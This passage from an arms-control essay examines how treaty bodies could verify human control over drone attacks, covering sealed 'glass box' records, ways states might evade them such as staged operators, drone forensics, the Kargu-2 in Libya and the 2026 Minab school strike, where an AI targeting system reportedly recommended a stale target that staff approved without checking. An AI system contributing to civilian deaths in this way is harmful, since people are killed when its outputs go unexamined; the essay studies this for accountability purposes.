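where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no violation. The formula follows from the hypergeometric distribution, the standard result in statistics for drawing items without putting them back.

If 10 of 1,000 recorded attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 50 recordings would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one violation. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the treaty body would need to check about 260 recordings. If only one attack had broken the rule, a sample of 50 would have a 5 per cent chance of including it.

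The required sample depends mainly on how common violations are. If one attack in a hundred breaks the rule, about 300 randomly chosen recordings give the treaty body a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, even if there were a million attacks. If only 10 of the million attacks were violations, it would need about 259,000 recordings for the same chance.

Good clues about which attacks to check help more than a larger sample. Suppose that suspiciously fast reactions draw attention to 100 of the 1,000 attacks, and that five of the 10 violations are among them. If the treaty body takes its 50 recordings from these 100, its chance of finding at least one violation rises from 40 to about 97 per cent.

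The assumption that examiners always recognise a violation is optimistic. If they recognised only half of the violations they saw, the chance of success with a random sample of 50 would fall from 40 to about 22 per cent. The calculation covers only attacks that the state recorded.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

A state could keep an attack out of the register by sending a drone without a glass box. Baker and colleagues describe the same weakness in certificates for AI computations, since a chip's owner could delete an inconvenient certificate or never make one. They think secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, may prevent this.

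Gubrud and Altmann would make states register all remotely operated weapons with the treaty body. If a registered drone attacked without an order, its glass box would still log the launch, and inspectors would find no matching order from a control station. This works only if the box survives and nobody has tampered with it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), a conference paper, Altmann also asks whether a blockchain could play a role. Each entry in a blockchain contains the hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry would leave a visible break, but a blockchain cannot reveal an attack that was never recorded.

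A state could also use drones it never registered. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need so much development and testing that a state would struggle to hide them. This is plausible for large aircraft but less so for small drones. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. To find unrecorded attacks, the treaty body would need outside evidence, such as witness accounts or captured drones. The register would make this evidence more useful, because if a bystander filmed a drone strike and the register had no entry for that time, the state would have to explain why.

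A state could also stop taking part. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether security devices designed for AI chips in data centres could provide assurances about drones, and warns that a state could end such verification and break its commitments at any moment. The arrangement could still last if both sides wanted it and each could retaliate when the other withdrew.

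### A staged operator

A state could let the drone's software choose the target and give the order while a soldier sits at the console and pretends to operate the controls. The recording would then show the soldier's hands on the controls, a command and valid identity codes. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They aim instead for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

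The soldier would have to perform during the attack itself, and examiners could compare the hand movements with the cursor and the logged commands. However, the glass box hashes whatever data it receives, so a film prepared in advance would also get a valid hash. A camera built into the sealed device would make this cheating harder.

Staging would also deprive the state of much of what makes autonomy attractive. Altmann's 2019 paper lists the military advantages, among them faster reactions, immunity to jamming and the need for fewer operators. A state that staged an operator for every attack would save few personnel. The drone would still need a working radio link, because its glass box has to receive the hash from the control station. It also could not react faster than the link allows, because the order has to come before the launch. To keep these advantages, the state would have to defeat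 the glass boxes or their clocks.

### Approval without judgement

A real operator may also approve whatever the software suggests. In their article for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026), Wan and colleagues describe a strike on a school that had been a civilian institution for more than a decade. The algorithm did not have this information and neither, in effect, did the people who deferred to it. A glass box could seal an accurate record of such an attack, showing a real officer, a genuine command and the times in the right order. The state could then truthfully say that a human had approved the attack, even though that person had added nothing to the software's decision.

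Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem in 2013. They criticised a 2012 US Defense Department directive for relying on human operators to "select" targets without making clear what selecting involves. They asked whether an operator could just say "Go" if the system showed only one possible target. Their treaty would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the likely harm, without relying on the machine's assessment. A commander who lacked this information would have to hold fire. The operator might also have to take an unmistakable action to fire and, if there was any ambiguity, a separate one beforehand to select the target.

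Examiners can compare the recording with these standards. If the screen showed only a coloured box around a blurred shape, the commander did not have enough information, no matter how long anyone looked at it. If the operator fired less than a second after the image appeared, he or she could not plausibly have weighed the harm to civilians. Most cases would be less clear. An officer who approves an attack after four seconds may have watched the same building for the previous two days, but the sealed recording does not show this because it starts just before the selection. Another officer may look at the screen for a minute without taking anything in.

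In his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2019), a written statement to the German parliament, Altmann said that it would be extremely difficult to make a responsible decision within a few seconds in a crisis between two fleets of armed drones. A supersonic missile takes about seven seconds to fly five kilometres. The scheme nevertheless sets no minimum time for a decision. A minimum would be easy to check, but an operator who trusted the software could meet it just by waiting.

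Several recordings of the same operator would be better evidence than one. If an officer approved 60 attacks in about three seconds each, the treaty body would have good reason to doubt that the officer had considered each one properly. But the scheme records only attacks, so the treaty body would not see the suggestions that the officer rejected. Suppose two officers have each approved 40 attacks, and one of them also rejected 60 suggestions while the other rejected none. Their sealed recordings could look the same. To tell them apart, the treaty body would need recordings of the rejected suggestions too. States would probably be even less willing to share these, because they would show how often the software was wrong.

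### Losing the link before impact

The original scheme works best for a drone that fires a missile and flies home. Small attack drones often fly into the target themselves, and jamming may cut the link in the last few seconds. Some use machine vision to guide themselves then, and Kallenborn notes that a human may still have selected the target. In that case the control station has a sealed recording of the operator choosing a vehicle but may have no recording of what the drone hit.

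This gap could be innocent or the result of cheating, because a jammed drone that stayed on its chosen target could leave the same incomplete record as a drone that found a new target by itself. If the treaty body treated every gap as a violation, it would punish armies whose enemies had good jammers, but if it excused every gap, any state could cheat and blame jamming.

Which gaps are acceptable depends on what human control means. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for ICRAC, discuss a Dutch approach under which commanders can exercise control when they plan an attack. If that is enough, a sealed record of the plan would satisfy the rule, and a drone could search for targets after losing contact. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a plan helps little with targets that appear unexpectedly, and that releasing an unrestrained weapon among civilians is dangerous. Gubrud and Altmann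 want a human to select each target, so under their rule a drone could perhaps finish an attack after losing contact but not look for another target.

They would exempt simple weapons such as heat-seeking missiles by counting them as automatic. Altmann's 2019 paper shows that this distinction is becoming less clear. Armed forces are extending the range of some "fire-and-forget" missiles so far that the crew can no longer designate the target at launch, and the missile has to search for it. The treaty would need to specify how much searching it allows. It could, for example, limit the time between the operator's last image and impact, which the treaty body could at least estimate from the sealed times.

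### Weapons destroyed on impact

In the 2013 scheme, the drone keeps its data until the state downloads them, which is impossible if the drone blows itself up. Altmann's 2024 version has the weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the control station computes and stores both hashes. This saves the data, but the drone no longer provides a separate record, because both hashes come from equipment in the same place, controlled by the same people. The 2024 version also depends on the radio link, so it may fail in the same attacks as the original scheme. Altmann writes that rules for these weapons still need to be worked out.

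Single-use drones are now too common to treat as an exception. Kallenborn writes that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones because they lose so many, and many of these drones are meant to be used only once. A scheme for checking attack records that works only for drones that return would miss a large share of the attacks in that war.

### Whether anyone has built it

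Sauer (2013), in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, introduced the scheme as a "first conceptual sketch", and nobody appears to have built or tested it since. In 2019, Altmann listed a test implementation among the tasks for researchers. In 2024 he was still calling for development and testing, first in simulations and later with real hardware and states' cooperation. He also wanted researchers to study systematically how states might cheat and how the scheme could cover close-in defence systems such as the American Phalanx. The ban would exempt these systems because they have to shoot down incoming missiles too quickly for a human to approve each shot.

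Altmann sees no big technical hurdle, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used. He wrote in 2019 that the effort would not be negligible, and in 2024 that the additional cost would be negligible compared with the cost of the drones. His confidence seems justified for the hashing, but less so for the glass boxes, which would have to detect launches reliably, keep accurate time during jamming and resist tampering by the army that carries them. Only a trial could show whether they do.

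He also suggests that states could start without a treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic. This would be a confidence-building measure, and the state would still choose which recordings to show.

Altmann based his case for acting in 2024 on the premise that weapons that search an area for targets "do not yet exist", although he allowed that early models may have been used in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023. Taken literally, the premise was already doubtful, because his own 2019 paper describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, as one of several precursors of autonomous weapons, some of them already deployed. The premise is easier to defend for weapons that search for vehicles or people, but the evidence there is also disputed. Kallenborn cites a 2021 United Nations report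 alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology.

It is unclear whether the premise still holds in October 2026. An army's inventory does not settle this, because the difference may lie only in the software. The sealed recordings would work the same way in either case. But Altmann also argued that a ban would not require armed forces to give up anything they strongly depended on, and he warned that this opportunity might disappear within a few years. If armies have since come to rely on such weapons, they have less reason to accept a ban or the glass boxes that would help enforce it.

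## What outsiders can establish without consent

Outsiders can collect evidence about a government without its permission, even if it turns away inspectors and keeps its attack records closed. Its drones crash on enemy ground, satellites photograph the places it bombs, rivals listen to its radio traffic, and some of its officials talk to journalists. Some past treaties also gave satellite monitoring legal protection.

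Inspectors have traditionally looked at how states make or buy weapons, because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials and equipment. Autonomous drones don't, so Kallenborn thinks investigators should start by looking for signs of autonomy while a weapon is in use, or afterwards.

### What a captured drone reveals

Suppose soldiers recover an attack drone that failed to explode, and investigators find no way for it to receive commands in flight. Kallenborn considers this strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously, since nobody could have approved its attack after launch. Investigators would have to check for a fibre-optic connection as well as a radio, because some drones are steered by cable. They would also have to rule out that a person chose the target before launch, since a drone sent to explode at fixed coordinates doesn't need a receiver either. The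 evidence is strongest if the drone also carries a camera and software for recognising targets.

Kallenborn calls the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. He probably overrates this evidence, because the drones that soldiers pick up in large numbers are small, and Mittelsteadt accepts that an ordinary processor may be enough to make those autonomous.

The lack of a working receiver can be stronger evidence that a drone was autonomous than the lack of an AI chip is that a human controlled it. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators would find no working receiver in 30 of 100 autonomous drones, but in only one of 100 human-controlled drones, where the crash had destroyed it. The finding is then 30 times as likely if the drone was autonomous, and would raise an investigator's confidence in autonomy from 50 to about 97 per cent. Now suppose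 that 60 of 100 human-controlled drones and 20 of 100 autonomous ones have no AI chip. A missing chip would raise the investigator's confidence in human control from 50 to only 75 per cent.

Flight logs could be better evidence than either because they record a particular flight. Kallenborn lists altitude data, images and video among the things investigators may recover. If the log also recorded the radio link, it might show that the link failed and that the drone then turned towards a vehicle it had not been following, which would be hard to explain if a person had chosen the vehicle. A log that ended with an operator's command would support the state's claim of human control, but it would not show how carefully the operator had looked. Because the state has not sealed these logs with a hash, as it would in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, other governments would also have to trust whoever captured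 the drone.

The data may be hard to get. Investigators can compare a commercial drone with known components and software, but they have no such reference for most military drones. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The drones that investigators can examine are mostly those that an enemy jammed or shot down, or that failed to explode, so they may not be typical of the ones that hit their targets.

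### Reaction speed and swarm size

Outsiders may also be able to detect a reaction too fast for a human, which is one of the clues that could prompt a treaty body to request a recording. Kallenborn suggests that sensors could pick it up. If a drone changes course towards a vehicle a tenth of a second after the vehicle leaves cover, no human operator can have made the choice. A slow reaction is much weaker evidence of human control, because a state could program its drones to wait two seconds.

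The number of drones is another clue to autonomy. Kallenborn argues that people probably can't control or coordinate hundreds of drones individually. However, drones following preprogrammed GPS routes can look much the same from the ground, and arms control experts have shown little concern about that kind of autonomy. He therefore considers a collective response to events more informative, such as many drones moving together to close a gap after air defences shoot some of them down.

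Even this evidence mostly shows that the drones fly themselves. One operator could let a swarm steer itself and still approve each target, or approve a list of 40 targets at once. Outsiders watching the attack would find it hard to tell such a swarm from one that chose its own targets, unless the strikes came too quickly for anyone to have approved them.

### Intercepts and contracts

An intercepted order to let drones fire without approval would be much more direct evidence of what a commander allowed. Kallenborn mentions such signals intelligence, along with policies, laws and public statements, and adds that an armed force has to fit any autonomous weapon into its doctrine, training and equipment. He treats this wider material as a way to judge whether a claim is plausible, but it helps only as far as the state is open about it.

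Procurement records have a similar limit. A contract for target-recognition software shows that an army bought a capability, but not which setting its crews use. Users may not even share the assumptions written into the contract. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, cites two people familiar with the Pentagon's contracts for one AI targeting system. They said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of its data, but that users of such tools often come to work on a different understanding.

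### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Security Council's panel of experts on Libya sanctions reported on the use there of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues, 2021) describes a war that began when forces affiliated with the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli in April 2019, and that dominated the first half of 2020. *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (Syriac Press, 2021) dates the drone's reported use to the siege of the city in spring 2020 and summarises the panel's finding as the likely first use of an autonomous weapon against people.

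The panel wrote that the retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged", which is less clear than the headlines. "Hunted down" suggests a drone that searched for its own targets, but "remotely engaged" could also describe a pilot attacking over a video link. Syriac Press adds that the Kargu-2 can fly to a place, select a target and kill without a remote operator, though this doesn't establish that its crew used it that way.

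Ismail Demir, the Turkish official who denied the panel's account, was an interested party, and outsiders cannot check his claim. His denial is also compatible with almost everything the panel could have learned from a wreck, because he disputed how the weapon was used and more or less conceded its capability.

It is not known whether an operator approved the attacks on the retreating soldiers. A flight log from one of the drones or an intercepted order to its crew might settle the question. Without either, the case supports only the claim that a drone capable of autonomous attack was probably in use in Libya, not the common claim that a machine is known to have chosen to kill people there.

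### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Wan and colleagues attributed the strike to an AI system with stale data and to people who deferred to it. The system helped people choose targets before launch, so the case bears on how much the people who approved the attack actually decided.

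Outsiders identified the weapon without American help. The UN Human Rights Council's existing fact-finding mission on Iran examined the strike. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an activist outlet's detailed summary of the mission's report, says the investigators interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos and munitions analysis. They counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next to it. Two munitions hit the school, the second after many children had moved to the upper floor. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that strayed from the base.

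Some of this material came from Iran, which controlled the site and had a motive to accuse the United States. But the investigative group Bellingcat worked out where a video from an Iranian news agency was filmed, and the footage showed a missile diving almost vertically into the compound. Iran doesn't own Tomahawks, but President Trump suggested in March that it might be responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks", as quoted in The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

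The strongest confirmation came from the accused state, which had little reason to invent findings against itself. In March two American officials told The Intercept that a military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible for the strike (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). According to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in May that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

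The number of dead is less certain. Shalev gives the Minab prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators' count of 157, including 123 children. Wan and colleagues give an Iranian figure of 168, and The Intercept reported at least 175. In all the counts, most of the victims were children. The UN mission settled on a figure of more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

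#### What the building was

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the Revolutionary Guards' navy still used other buildings on the block. A legal analysis in Just Security therefore called the status of the school building the key factual dispute. Commercial satellite images do much to resolve it. According to the Los Angeles Times, they show that the walls and entrances separating the school from the base were apparently complete by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The UN mission found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

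The dates still don't fully agree. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* noted that reports differed on when the building became a school. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. If the commercial images are dated correctly, images from around 2019 should have shown the school, so either the military's images were older or somebody failed to notice the school in them.

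Officials told Bloomberg that one American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

#### How the decision was made

Almost everything known about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first day, with more than 1,000 targets hit within 24 hours, left too little time to check each one. Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources for commanders. Staff loaded the outdated entry for the school into Maven with other potential targets, and the school was among the sites recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, and Maven reduced much of the work to minutes.

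These officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. They also pointed to cuts in the teams that try to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site before the strike. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

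Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials quoted by Military Times also blamed the people who had compiled the stale data. These accounts agree that the false entry did not originate in Maven, but differ over whether its users had good reason to expect it to catch the mistake. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the intelligence again and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that Maven had not done so before, or not well enough.

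The role of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, is even less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure does not show that the school was one of them. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

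The UN mission gave a different account of the intelligence. It found that the United States had acted on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify this properly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, because a report about a commander might have put the compound on the list, and the outdated entry might have led planners to treat the school as part of it. But the two accounts imply different failures, and nobody outside the American government can say which mattered more.

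The mission also concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, which it considered a war crime. It made this judgement about what people knew without having seen their files. Shalev writes that the mission sent Washington three letters and got no reply. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The White House rejected the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

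The evidence on the decision is narrower than it looks. The Free Press Journal and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* both retell the Bloomberg investigation, so all three articles rest on the same interviews. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen people, and officials rarely make up failures by their own side. But an official who opposed the staff cuts might stress them, and one who had approved the target list might blame the software.

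### Who holds the evidence

According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike on a school in Iran that the United States was responsible, and by September the Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In July, members of Congress were pressing for the release of its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In late November the Pentagon had still not named the causes, according to a Russian news report that relays an article in The Atlantic (72news.ru, 2026, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*).

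Many outsiders examined the Minab strike closely, and within months they had good evidence of what was hit and with which weapon. The American inquiry pointed the same way. Their knowledge of how people chose the target depended on leaks, which are more likely in a country with a free press and a divided government. There were no comparable leaks in the Libyan case, and outsiders have learned nothing about human control there beyond what the panel and the Turkish government said. A News observed in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

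Commercial satellites and online video have given journalists and UN investigators some of the monitoring abilities that only governments once had. These outsiders still have no comparable substitute for intercepted orders, or for the radar and satellite systems that track missiles in flight. The states that collect this intelligence choose what to publish. They may expose a rival's violation and keep quiet about an ally's. Even an honest government may withhold an intercept because publishing it would prompt the rival to change its codes.

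Kallenborn wants international and non-governmental organisations to invest in drone forensics, particularly in ways to tell whether a weapon can operate autonomously. Better forensics would make outsiders less dependent on what governments release, at least about recovered weapons. It would have added little at Minab, where outsiders could identify the missile from fragments but could not learn from them who had approved the target or what that person had seen on the screen.

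## What a state's own report can and cannot prove

A state nearly always knows more than outsiders about how its own officers choose targets, as the Minab strike showed. If states reported regularly on how their forces use AI, other governments would learn things that satellites cannot detect, but the information would come from the party with the most reason to hide it.

A state's own report is evidence of compliance only if a state that broke its commitment would struggle to write the same report. The report must therefore be specific enough that it could be false, and it must cover a known baseline. Others must be able to cross-check it, and a false report must have consequences for the state.

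### What makes a report informative

No rival could disprove a state's claim that "our armed forces use AI responsibly". A ministry takes a bigger risk if it reports that its forces made 4,100 attacks with a certain drone last year and that an operator selected the target in every one, because a single flight log showing that the drone chose its own target in one of those attacks would prove the report false.

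A baseline is a complete list of whatever the report is about, such as weapons, units or attacks. Suppose a ministry reports that its lawyers reviewed and approved 14 new weapons. That is reassuring if the baseline shows that the ministry bought 14 new weapons that year, and much less so if it bought 60. A state can report truthfully on every unit it lists and still leave out a unit that breaks the rule. Baker and colleagues treat checking what a state has declared and ruling out undeclared activity as separate tasks.

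The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has the most developed system of cross-checking. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how its analysts compare three streams of information about once a year: what the state reports, what the agency's own inspectors collect, and everything else, including news articles, scientific papers and tips from other governments. States must list the nuclear material at a plant by type, quantity, form and location. Such a list can conflict with what inspectors find, because the quantities have to add up:

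missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

For example, a plant that starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280 should end it with 1,020. If inspectors find 1,005, the state has to explain the other 15, although small differences can come from measurement error.

A state could report its attack drones in the same way, listing how many it bought, used, lost and still holds. Other governments could compare these figures with factory sales and with the wrecks found at the front. The comparison might show that the state had left attacks out of its records, but not whether a person had approved the attacks.

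Whether a false report is worth the risk depends on the chance of exposure. If *G* is what the state gains by lying, *p* the probability that others expose the lie and *C* what exposure would cost, lying pays when

*G* > *p* × *C*.

If nobody checks a state's report, the probability of detecting a false statement is close to zero, and even a severe penalty does little to deter one. The penalty may also be domestic. A minister who misleads parliament may lose office, but officials rarely lose their careers for misleading a foreign ministry. The same statement is therefore somewhat better evidence in a parliamentary answer than in a diplomatic paper, provided that parliament can find out the truth.

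### How much a clean report should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer thinks it 70 per cent likely that a state keeps its promise of human control. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Compliant states report that they comply 95 per cent of the time, since a few miss the deadline or fill in the form badly. Violators report compliance 90 per cent of the time, since a few prefer to stay silent. Among 1,000 states like this one, 700 would comply, and 665 of them would file a clean report. Of the 300 violators, 270 would do so too. The probability that a state with a clean report really complies is therefore

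665 / (665 + 270) ≈ 0.71.

The report has raised the observer's confidence from 70 to about 71 per cent. Now suppose that an auditor examines each state, and that compliant states still pass 95 per cent of the time but violators only 30 per cent. Only 90 violators would pass, and the probability becomes

665 / (665 + 90) ≈ 0.88.

The observer would learn more from a missing report than from a clean one. In the example, 35 compliant states and 30 violators do not report compliance, so the observer's confidence that a silent state is complying should fall from 70 to about 54 per cent. A failed audit would reduce it to about 14 per cent.

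Ten years of clean reports are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because the same ministry writes them all, often by updating last year's text, and a violator that lied in the first year has every reason to repeat the lie. If each report were separate evidence, ten of them would raise the observer's confidence to about 80 per cent, but the observer should stay much closer to 71 per cent.

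The least certain number in any real calculation would be the rate at which violators file clean reports. Nobody can count the violators who were never caught, so the observer has to guess the rate from violators' incentives and the few known cases.

### Biological weapons: reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 while it ran a large secret biological weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

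More states now send in these annual returns than ever before. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on talks in Geneva, 106 did so in 2023 and 113 in 2024, which is still only about 60 per cent of the convention's 189 parties. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small support unit, told diplomats in August 2025 that his unit had received 102 returns for the year, 14 more than at the same point in 2024, according to the United Nations' transcript, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Only 67 had arrived by the April deadline. The number of parties that had never sent one had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35.

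States use the forms to list certain laboratories, their biological defence programmes, outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The forms have no line for a current weapons programme, so a violator can lie by leaving a laboratory out. They also omit some activities that worry other governments. Russia, for example, wants states to add animal vaccine plants and the military biomedical work they carry out in other countries. States last revised the forms substantially in 1991, and biology has changed a great deal since.

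Honest states also send in poor returns. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for UNIDIR, notes that some returns contradict public information about a country's laboratories, or declare no major changes even though its biotechnology industry has advanced. Officials may have run out of time or failed to coordinate with other agencies. Feakes reported that many of the officials who compile returns cannot legally require other ministries to give them information. An observer who finds an error therefore cannot easily tell a careless state from a dishonest one.

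Few governments look for errors anyway. At a workshop in 2024, Feakes's unit asked officials from the parties whether they read other states' returns. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 29 per cent said never, 30 per cent hardly ever, 34 per cent sometimes and 7 per cent regularly. Journalists and researchers can do little to make up for this, because 65 per cent of the states that reported in 2025 let only other governments see their returns. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists restricted access, a lack of analysis, and doubts about completeness and accuracy among the system's main problems.

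The exchange's designers never meant it to be a verification system, so it would be unfair to call it a failed one. Feakes told the diplomats that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", and CBW Events reports broad agreement that they contain too little detail to judge compliance. A working group has been discussing stronger measures since 2023. Its ninth session, in August 2026, produced only a brief procedural report and further revisions of a draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). One session remains, in December.

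### Chemical weapons: declarations, then inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also starts with self-reports. States declare any chemical weapons they hold, the factories that made them, and industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to check these declarations on site. The inspectors confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, the last of which, in the United States, was gone by July 2023.

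Routine inspections mainly test what a state has declared. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard agent, which inspectors examined. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared more mustard agent and some filled artillery shells that his officials had hidden. The inspectors had been right about the declared stock, but Gaddafi's government had not shown them the rest.

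A detailed report can help inspectors even when it is false, as Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons did. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Because the declaration named sites, substances and quantities, inspectors could compare it with their samples and interviews. They kept finding gaps, and Syria had to amend it repeatedly. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks after joining. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW. That was a small penalty for a government fighting for its survival, so the prospect of exposure was unlikely to stop it.

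The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory to look for hidden stocks. The accused state has no right to refuse, although the treaty organisation's executive council can block a request by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member is known to have requested one in the nearly three decades since the treaty took effect. An accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The right to request an inspection may still deter some states, but a government planning to hide a stockpile could reasonably assume that nobody will use it.

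### New START: exchanging data and counting warheads

The New START treaty of 2010, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each under the treaty's counting rules, came closest to meeting all the conditions for an informative report. Twice a year, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers and their bases. Every missile had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when it moved or scrapped one.

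Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. In one type, inspectors at a missile base received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They then chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the objects inside, which the hosts could keep covered. The hosts had to hand over the list before they knew which missile the inspectors would pick, so they risked being caught if they gave a false number for any missile. Inspecting one missile therefore made the figures for all the others more credible.

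The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, so for the treaty's last three years it relied largely on Russia's word about warheads. In May 2023 the United States published its own totals, which Russian inspectors could no longer check either. The treaty expired in February 2026.

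States therefore lost the means of checking each other just when they distrusted each other most. The old data kept some value because missiles and submarines take years to build, so the last verified figures still put rough bounds on what Russia could have deployed. A verified baseline for drone software, however, could be out of date within a week.

### The case for reporting anyway

A state's report may be worth writing even if it proves almost nothing. Once a state has listed its laboratories or AI systems, inspectors can later compare the list with what they find, as they did in Syria. CBW Events points out that compiling a report also makes a government find out what is going on under its jurisdiction, and gets ministries that rarely talk to each other to do so. This could matter for military AI, because the office that signs a promise of human control may not know which drone units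 have switched off the approval step.

Reporting also creates contacts and expectations. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, argues that talks about confidence-building measures are valuable in themselves, because they are often a first step towards keeping diplomatic channels open. Puscas observes that when a state suddenly abandons a long-standing practice of voluntary reporting, others react sternly, as if it had broken an obligation. In the invented figures too, a state's silence gives others more reason for suspicion than a clean report gives them for trust. But silence is evidence only where nearly every compliant state reports. About two in five parties to the Biological Weapons Convention sent no report even in the record year, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign of a weapons programme.

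Supporters also hope that weak measures will lead to strong ones. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, says that such measures can "start small" and grow into formal rules. European history offers some support. Thirty-five states agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to exchange information about major military activities voluntarily. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 made such measures verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information.

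The biological weapons exchange began at about the same time as the Stockholm agreement, but almost 40 years later it still has no inspections. Negotiators spent years drafting a protocol that would have added them, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the text. Reporting may have helped prepare states for further measures in both cases, but the main rivals wanted to go further only in Europe. Some parties to the biological convention see voluntary measures as a distraction from verification, while others see them as a way to try out ideas for it. Puscas found a similar split in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, where some states insist that confidence-building measures must not replace a treaty and others treat them as a goal in themselves.

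### What proposals on military AI would have states disclose

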